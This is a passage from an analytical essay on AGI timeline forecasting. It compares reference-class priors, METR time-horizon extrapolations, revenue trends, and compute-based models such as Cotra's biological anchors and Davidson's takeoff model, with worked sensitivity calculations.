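Even within a single reference class, that of scientific fields' explicit goals, estimates range from 1/3,000 to 1/50. As of 2020, these imply a probability of 0.5% to 12% that AGI arrives by 2036.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the explainer, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, went further and called the prior useless, arguing that AGI research had no clear first trial and that the chance of success on that trial would not help predict later ones. A forecaster can easily avoid the first objection by choosing a chance of success over the first century instead. But the reply in that discussion was that the first-trial probability and the reference classes largely determine the forecast, which makes the quality of the classes even more important.

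The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the report before publication. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with the difficulty of judging papers whose key assumptions are scattered through the text. The published version at least collects its inputs in one table, and readers can replace them using an online tool.

The best defence of reference classes is that a loosely grounded number is better than one known to be wrong. In 1956, Laplace's rule gave a 91% chance of success within ten years, and none of the four classes supports anything close to that. This is a good reason to prefer the framework to Laplace's rule, but a much weaker reason to believe 1/300 in particular, because 1/100 and 1/1,000 avoid the mistake equally well and their forecasts differ by a factor of six.

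Forecasters can also check reference classes against history, which is an advantage over partitions. Davidson suggested listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the 20th century, applying the method to each, and seeing whether the probabilities matched what happened. The 2021 report doesn't include this test. Such a test would also help with hindsight, because anyone who chooses a first-trial probability today already knows that AGI did not arrive in the 20th century. If that knowledge influences the choice, the forecaster counts the century's failures twice, and the forecast probability comes out too low.

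Such a test would not fix the framework's insensitivity to exactly how AGI is defined. Davidson concedes that a definition slightly easier or harder to meet would probably lead to the same judgements about reference classes, and so to the same dates.

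## Extrapolating measured trends

Trend extrapolation starts from measurements of what AI systems can do, which Davidson's priors leave out. The forecaster needs a measured series, a threshold that stands for AGI, and a functional form (a type of curve, such as a straight line or an exponential). Past data can help the forecaster choose a curve, but only over the range the data cover. The forecaster also has to assume that whatever produced the trend so far will go on producing it.

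### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR tests models on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which range from a second of work to more than 20 hours. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

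To find out how long a task takes a person, METR pays professionals to do it as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If two people take 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours.) According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. But they have little context for each task, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on expert estimates instead.

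Each model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The horizon is h, since the formula gives 1/2 when t = h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, are close to h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. With those values, the chance of success is 80% for a task of about 1.2 hours, 50% for one of 12 hours and 20% for one of 120 hours. The 20% figure is extrapolated purely from the curve, because no task in the set takes longer than 30 hours.

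The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of a given length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR estimates the horizons without using the release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method, as Nguyen and Fithian point out.

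### The doubling time since March 2025

In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from August 2025, put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported a doubling every four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and every three months for those from 2025 alone.

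By then the best models were close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The enlarged task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the set nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

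The next estimate needed harder tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold each year, compared with 3.3-fold if they double every seven months.

A crude check supports the faster rate. Going from one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months from March 2025 takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, although the two horizons come from different sets of tasks. At the original rate, the horizon would have reached only about seven hours.

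### From a horizon to a date

Getting from 27 hours to a threshold takes log₂(threshold/27) doublings. A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 away.

| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 9 months: September 2027 | 18 months: June 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 22 months: autumn 2028 | 43 months: mid-2030 |
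| 80,000 hours (a 40-year career) | 42 months: spring 2030 | 81 months: summer 2033 |

Raising the threshold tenfold adds only 12 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% has about the same effect if β is 0.6, because the 80% horizon is then a tenth of the 50% horizon.

The growth rate affects the forecast date more when the threshold is further away. In 2025, METR extended its seven-month doubling trend and projected that AI would reach tasks that take a person a working month in 2030. The faster rate in the table now gives 2027.

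The right rate to use is not obvious. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. That expansion has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of training compute. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and every seven months afterwards, it would reach a working year in mid-2029.

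### Curves that bend upwards

All of these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant. In a list of the method's limitations, METR (2026) gives a good argument that it can't stay constant forever. AGI could complete projects of any length that people can, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. Growth would have to become superexponential at some point, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

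If the next doubling takes D months and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction s, the time needed for n doublings is

D × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)/s

As n increases, this approaches D/s, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date.

| From 27 hours, starting with a 3.6-month doubling | Working month | Working year | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% longer | 10 months | 29 months | never |
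| Constant doubling time | 9 months | 22 months | never |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 9 months | 17 months | 36 months |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | 8 months | 13 months | 18 months |

The curves hardly differ at first, even though the accelerating one reaches infinity in May 2028 and the constant-rate one never does. The two doublings from 27 to 108 hours take 7.2 months at a constant rate and 6.5 months if each doubling takes 20% less time than the last. This three-week difference is too small to detect when the uncertainty in a single model's horizon is a factor of two or more.

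In its March 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. More recent data make other shapes more plausible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, including METR's, progress had accelerated. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. A separate reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached the same conclusion.

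A pair of straight lines suggests a single change in how companies train models, after which the exponential continues at a new rate, while a steadily accelerating curve suggests that progress feeds on itself. The choice between them greatly affects the results of larger models that use the horizon as an input. METR noted in January 2026 that the AI Futures Project's model could put the first Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050, depending on the one parameter that controls how the doubling time changes.

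The trend could also slow down. A logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, fits badly because the data show no slowdown. But until a slowdown begins, the data provide almost no information about where the curve would level off. METR warns that tiny differences in the data would produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

### No agreed horizon for AGI

A forecaster who knew the curve exactly would still need a threshold, and the meaning of a task's length becomes less clear as tasks get longer. METR asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager over those three years, or do the whole job without any feedback. None of the tasks involves interacting with a person, so the measurements can't show which is true.

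Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that many year-long tasks exist. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but a project that takes years of labour is usually a collection of much shorter tasks that a team can divide up. If that were always true, AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. If "consistently" means an 80% success rate and β is still 0.6, this quite low threshold corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 800 hours, which is 18 months away at the faster rate. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

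An 80% success rate may also be too low a threshold. METR points out that some work isn't worth handing over to a model that is less than 98% reliable. A 99% horizon would be very hard to measure, however. It would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, and if 2% of them were faulty, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

AGI also has to cover much more than software. METR reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. One estimate gave a 2025 model a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. If every field improved at the same rate, a 40- to 100-fold gap would mean a lag of 19 to 24 months at the faster rate. METR found exponential trends in several other fields, although the data there are less reliable.

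### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Horizon estimates depend heavily on how METR analyses the results. In METR (2026), leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Fitting other reasonable curves cut recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Correcting for noise in the human completion times might cut them by around 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. The choice of tasks matters most, often changing estimates by a factor of two in either direction.

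In one of these checks, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change made its performance better than it really was. The fitted curve can't easily fit failures on very easy tasks, so a few of them flatten it and move its 50% point towards longer tasks.

Mistakes like these affect forecast dates much less than they affect judgments of a particular model. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the trend's slope unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every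 variation. At the faster rate, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast date by about four months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* likewise finds that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, but that correcting them moves timelines by no more than about a year.

The most serious point in Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is that errors in the human completion times may grow with task length, which would change the slope. Witkin estimates that the original study had about three successful human attempts per task, many by people from METR employees' professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, and Witkin thinks the bonuses for speed were too uncertain to remove the incentive to go slowly. When METR compared contractors with its own engineers on real problems in its own code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin suspects that knowing the field saves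 more time on long tasks than on short ones.

As a rough example, suppose the one-hour tasks really take an expert an hour but the 27-hour tasks take only a fifth of the measured time, or 5.4 hours. The rise from March 2025 to November 2026 would then be 2.4 doublings instead of 4.75, and the doubling time would be 8.2 months instead of 4.2. If the measured times were five times too long for every task, the doubling time would not change.

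A related bias would work in the opposite direction. If stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, the measured times for long tasks would be too short, and true progress would be faster than the trend shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this. METR concedes that it may have misjudged the acceleration in 2025, because most of its longer tasks have no measured times. Random errors and errors common to all tasks have little effect on the doubling time, but nobody has yet ruled out an error that depends on task length. Even in the example above, horizons still grow exponentially, so Witkin's conclusion that the graph is almost uninformative is too strong.

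### Verifiable and open-ended work

METR's original tasks all have answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning works best on this kind of task, and companies use it heavily, so progress on these tasks may be faster than on others. METR admits that this bias is hard to avoid, because companies can train on any task that a computer can grade.

Epoch AI found some evidence of such a gap. The three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics. The fourth, which did not accelerate, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. In METR's original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which had more of the complications of real work. This figure is out of date because the models were from early 2025.

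METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports these results and says that METR now rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is clear progress, but forecasters can't calculate a doubling time from two grades a year apart, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

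*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does the work their staff give it. For the same models and an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, but these compare each company's figure with an estimate for the best model available, so the smaller ratios are fairer.

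Naam's METR figures are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than measured directly. The tasks may not be comparable either. Naam discusses the objection that some of the work may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no AI could ever have an 80% horizon above zero.

Taken at face value, a ratio of 33 corresponds to a lag of five doublings, or 18 months at the faster rate. If ability at real work grew as fast as METR's trend, the lag would delay AGI by no more than those 18 months. Naam says this ability grows more slowly, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company can't settle the matter, but a persistent difference in growth rates would undermine METR-based forecasts far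 more than the ratio itself.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If this is right, METR's trend is a reasonable guide to when AI will do well-specified programming, but forecasts of AGI need a separate estimate for everything else. The gap might still close quickly if skill at verifiable work carries over to open-ended work, or if AI that programs well helps researchers find better ways to train judgement.

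### Extrapolating revenue

Revenue avoids some of these problems because customers pay for messy, open-ended work as well as work that a program can check. If a leading AI company has annual revenue of $20 billion at the end of 2025, and this grows 4.1-fold every year, it reaches $100 trillion after ln(5,000)/ln(4.1) = 6.0 years, around the end of 2031. That is roughly the size of the world economy, so a forecaster might treat this as the latest plausible date for AI that can do most paid work.

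The calculation is even more sensitive to the growth rate than the horizon forecasts are. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons* put AI companies' revenue growth at about tenfold a year, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2029. If revenue only doubled each year, the date would be 2038.

Its main weakness is that it assumes what it is supposed to predict. A company can't take in $100 trillion a year unless AI already does an enormous share of the world's work, so extending the line that far presupposes something like AGI. The early data can't show whether revenue will reach that level, because growth that later levels off looks almost the same at first. If the market could never exceed $1 trillion and revenue followed a logistic curve with the same initial growth rate, revenue would be $77 billion after one year, compared with $82 billion on the exponential. After three years, it would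 be about $580 billion, compared with $1.4 trillion.

The $100 trillion threshold is also doubtful, because competition could make AGI so cheap that it never earns close to that much.

### The choice of axes

Extrapolating a trend raises the choice-of-variable problem again, because whether the trend is a straight line depends on the axes. A straight line therefore only looks like the neutral choice, as an even spread of probability did.

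Changing the horizon's unit from hours to minutes doesn't affect the forecast date, because the threshold changes with it. A change of scale that bends the trend line does affect the forecast. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If each step took AI a year, its progress would look steady on METR's axis and accelerating on an axis of difficulty. Forecasters using the same results would therefore extend a straight line or an upward-bending curve, depending on which axis they used.

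As before, a forecaster has to choose between years and compute for the horizontal axis. Training compute grew three- to fourfold a year, according to research that *METR Time Horizons* cites, and horizons grew at about the same rate, so a horizon that depended on the calendar and one that was proportional to compute would have produced the same graph. Their forecasts would differ if compute growth slowed. At 1.3-fold growth a year, the rate after 2032 in the earlier example, a horizon proportional to compute would double only every 32 months. The faster growth in horizons since 2024 suggests that the link to compute was never that simple, but a forecaster can't work out the link from a plot of horizons against dates.

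## Models based on training compute

Some forecasters assume that compute and ability are linked, and that a company could train AGI with enough compute. They estimate how much compute would be enough and when a company will have it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the roboticist Hans Moravec used this idea in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, based on the brain's operations per second, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

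### The structure the models share

The forecaster first estimates the compute requirement, which is the amount of compute it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of some base year. Nobody knows this amount, so the estimate is a probability distribution.

The forecaster then projects how much effective compute companies will have:

effective compute = spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year

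An algorithm that reaches the same result with half the compute counts as a doubling of effective compute. The chance of AGI by a given year is the probability that the effective compute available by then is at least the amount AGI requires.

Growth rates are easiest to combine as doublings per year. If spending doubles every two years, and both the price of compute and the compute needed for a given result halve every 2.5 years, effective compute doubles 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 times a year. It therefore grows 2.5-fold, or 0.39 orders of magnitude, each year.

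Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* defends the assumption behind these models, arguing that AI improves fundamentally because companies use more compute, and that better algorithms and data matter mainly because they make larger scale possible.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known model of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written for Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, which here means AI that would bring about a second industrial revolution. Cotra could not directly measure the compute needed to train TAI, so she compared it with several quantities from biology, the "anchors".

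Three of the six anchors start from the brain, which Cotra took to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much to run, and would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The cost of training is then

FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

The number of examples needed to train a model rises roughly with its number of parameters to the power 0.8. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs about 6.3 times as many examples. Each example also takes ten times as much compute, so training the larger model takes about 63 times as much compute in total.

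Cotra was most uncertain about the middle term, which she called the effective horizon length. This is the amount of experience a model has to go through before it gets useful feedback. Feedback on a customer-service reply might take seconds or minutes, while learning to plan a long project might take months or years per example. The median requirement ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on this length. METR's time horizon is a different quantity, which measures what a finished model can do.

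The lifetime and evolution anchors are the two biological figures that Davidson borrowed. By the age of about 32, a brain has performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra set the lifetime anchor's median a thousand times higher because AI systems learn from far more data than a person sees. For evolution, she assumed 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), over 10¹⁶ seconds, for a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. The genome anchor assumes a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, but that each training example takes years.

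| Anchor | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | about 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | about 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | about 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
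| More than any anchor implies | no estimate | 10% |

Cotra then adjusted for the absence of transformative AI in 2020. The largest training run had used about 10²³ FLOP, so she assigned zero probability to smaller requirements. She also reduced the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷ FLOP, because companies could already have afforded many of those runs and would have had good reason to pay for them. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and hardly affected most of the other anchors.

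*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the projection. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so a run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years and the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of GDP. By 2040, $100 billion would buy 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If algorithms also improved at the middle of her range, they would be 256 times as efficient as in 2020, and the same $100 billion would buy 6.6 × 10³² FLOP of effective compute.

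Cotra (2022) recalled the result as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

### A prior inside the mechanism

An example with made-up inputs shows how much such a forecast depends on the estimate of the compute needed to train AGI. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of this requirement follows a normal distribution with a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 3, so the forecaster is about two-thirds sure that AGI needs between 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ FLOP. Suppose also that companies have 10²⁷ FLOP now, and that each year training compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. All the FLOP figures use today's algorithms as the baseline.

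In five years, effective compute reaches 10³²·⁹ FLOP. The normal distribution puts 48.7% of its probability below that level, but 2.3% of it is below 10²⁷ FLOP, where AGI would already exist. Removing that part and rescaling gives

(48.7% − 2.3%)/(100% − 2.3%) = 47%

If the mean is 36 instead of 33, the chance falls to 15%, although every measurable input is the same. The width of the distribution also matters:

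| Chance of AGI within five years | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 3 | Standard deviation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 33 | 46% | 47% | 40% |
| Mean 36 | 0.1% | 15% | 25% |

Someone who thinks AGI needs about 10³⁶ FLOP can therefore call it almost impossible within five years or give it a one in four chance, depending on how confident they are in that figure.

This mechanistic model turns beliefs about compute into beliefs about dates, but it can't supply the beliefs about compute, which come from a broad prior. Choosing the variable for that prior is as much a problem here as it was for Davidson. A log-uniform prior from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ FLOP would give a probability of 5.9/14, or 42%.

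The mechanism is still useful because a forecaster can measure growth in compute and revise the date if it slows, which an even spread over calendar years doesn't allow. The yearly chance of AGI can also rise after years without success, whereas under Laplace's rule it only falls. With a mean of 33, the chance is 3% in the first year and 30% in the sixth if AGI hasn't arrived by then, because effective compute is passing through the most probable part of the range.

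### Yudkowsky's objection to brain comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected the whole method in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". His main argument is that a brain and a machine can use computation in completely different ways, so the amount one uses doesn't show how much the other needs. The compute a machine needs depends on how much its designers know. Designers with no understanding of intelligence might need as much compute as evolution used, while designers who understood it well might need less than a single brain uses. Measuring the brain more accurately would not show where today's researchers fall between those extremes.

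Astral Codex Ten illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist extends the trend in ship size to find when ships will be as large as the Moon.

Yudkowsky also expected the important advance to be a new method, which a steady rate of algorithmic progress would represent badly. He argued that if existing methods were not going to produce AGI until the 2050s, the many people looking for better ones would probably find them before then. He therefore thought Cotra's median was too late, whether AGI came from existing methods or new ones.

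One reply is that Cotra's model already allows for much of this. It gives a 5% probability to a requirement close to a human lifetime's computation, and it lowers the requirement smoothly as algorithms improve. But this is a weak answer to someone who expects a sudden change.

A better reply is to treat the anchors as bounds on AI timelines rather than precise estimates. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, makes this case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms. The evolution anchor works well as a bound because it assumes only that researchers can search for an intelligent system about as efficiently as natural selection did, not that machines must resemble brains. Cotra thought researchers could probably do much better, since evolution had noisy feedback and far larger populations than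 it needed. Such a bound supports the claim that AGI will probably arrive before some date, but not a median of 2050, which came from the brain-sized networks in the middle of the range.

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) looks back at the dispute. No new method had replaced deep learning, and progress had been mostly smooth, with one acceleration around 2024 when reasoning models appeared. This favours Cotra's view of how AI would improve, but Yudkowsky's expectation of AGI well before 2050 now looks right. Alexander adds that the stranger anchors hardly matter, because the forecast barely changes if the only anchor kept is a brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days. This doesn't defend the forecast against Yudkowsky, because the remaining anchor is still a comparison with the brain.

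David Schneider-Joseph identifies a related weakness in a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated how much less efficient AI would be than a brain by relying on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later, even though the estimate was supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020.

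The anchors are a reason to spread probability over many orders of magnitude and to doubt that AGI needs more than 10⁴¹ FLOP. But they provide little basis for preferring a mean of 33 to a mean of 36, even though that choice changed the result in the example from 47% to 15%. The AI Futures Project's later model therefore sets its requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons.

### Partial automation, feedback and investment

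In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on its own development before it reaches the requirement. Davidson dropped this assumption in the 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, which credits many of its core ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman.

Davidson's model divides work into many tasks, some of which AI can do with much less effective compute than others. Under Davidson's settings, training AI that can do every task takes 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and training AI that can do 20% of them takes 10,000 times less. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, crossing that gap would take ten years.

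Two kinds of feedback shorten the crossing. Companies spend more on AI as it becomes useful, and AI takes over some of the research on algorithms and chips. In a simplified version, if AI does a share f of research tasks at almost no cost and the human researchers move to the rest, research effort rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). That is 1.25 when AI does 20% of the tasks, 2 at 50%, and 10 at 90%. The model puts the extra effort into an equation like Davidson's earlier one for research effort, in which new ideas become harder to find. The gain in efficiency then raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks.

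*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the model's original date for AGI at 2040, while Astral Codex Ten gives a median of 2043. Updating the figures for compute and algorithms moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

GATE, a model from Epoch AI, sets the requirement in the same way and also lets AI automate research. Its main addition is to calculate how much an economy would invest in AI given the gains from automation, rather than use a spending curve drawn by the forecaster. Larger expected gains lead to more spending, which brings automation closer. The spending forecast therefore depends on how well investors foresee those gains and how quickly they act on them. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034.

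GATE and the updated version of Davidson's model now roughly agree, but they estimate the compute requirement in the same way, so their agreement is not strong evidence that the estimate is right.

### Which inputs were wrong

Most of Cotra's inputs held up well. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares her inputs and Davidson's with later data from Epoch AI. Both forecasters came close on spending and the price of compute, so they roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. They did not account for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when the later estimate was 200%. Alexander says they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 were lower still, at about 2.5-fold.

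An error of that size compounds. Over ten years, gains of 30% a year make algorithms 14 times as efficient, while gains of 200% a year make them 59,000 times as efficient. The difference is 3.6 orders of magnitude, more than the gap between the two means in the example.

Cotra had relied mainly on the ImageNet result that Davidson also used, which implies an improvement of 72% a year. She then lowered the rate because researchers can't directly optimise for transformative AI as they can for a simple benchmark. This adjustment accounts for about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from using ImageNet, an easy task with less room left for improvement than the most advanced language models had. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

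Alexander concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. As evidence, he cites a 2025 recalculation by John Crox, in which Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. But in that recalculation, faster growth in compute and efficiency moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift, to 2030, came from cutting the requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³² FLOP, based on a judgement that the best AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. The new requirement is arguably better grounded than a comparison with the brain, but it is still a guess.

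A sensitivity test could have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress. The 2022 Astral Codex Ten post included one, but it changed several inputs at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This made the forecast look more robust than it was, because the test combined faster algorithmic progress with slower falls in the price of compute and a lower limit on spending, which partly offset it. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for these growth rates instead of distributions. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

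Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test the core assumptions of such models as rigorously as they would test a climate model.

### Current growth and its limits

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar spent on chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give roughly the same fivefold rate. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in September 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

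Companies don't always use extra compute to train larger models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model used to take about a hundred times as much compute for initial training as the last. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, but OpenAI used less, after the large GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people.

Some sources of the fivefold growth also can't continue indefinitely. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that if runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless companies use more chips at once. Chip supply is another limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The top companies have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts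 the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Once the top companies hold most of the world's supply, their growth will depend on total production, and Epoch AI notes that annual investment in AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. The standard estimate, from data up to 2023, is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a factor of 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. It measures how much less compute later models need to match an existing ability, and matching an ability may be easier than reaching it first. A 2026 essay from Epoch AI reviews estimates from 1.1 to 300 and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

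These rates give very different estimates of how much of Cotra's range AI has already covered. Grok 4 came out in 2025, five years after her report. If algorithms had improved at the rate she expected, matching its training with 2020 algorithms would take about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It would take 10²⁹ FLOP if they had improved threefold a year, and 5 × 10³¹ FLOP if they had improved tenfold a year. The last figure is above her median for a brain-sized network with quick feedback.

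The effect on forecasts is just as large. The table uses the earlier made-up example, with a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 3, and varies only the growth rates.

| Growth in training compute | Growth in efficiency | AGI within five years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Cotra, after 2025) | 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 7% | 16 years |
| 2.5-fold (chip production) | 3-fold | 28% | 7 years |
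| 5-fold | 2-fold | 35% | 6 years |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 47% | 5 years |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 79% | 3.6 years |
| 5-fold | 50-fold | 98% | 2.5 years |

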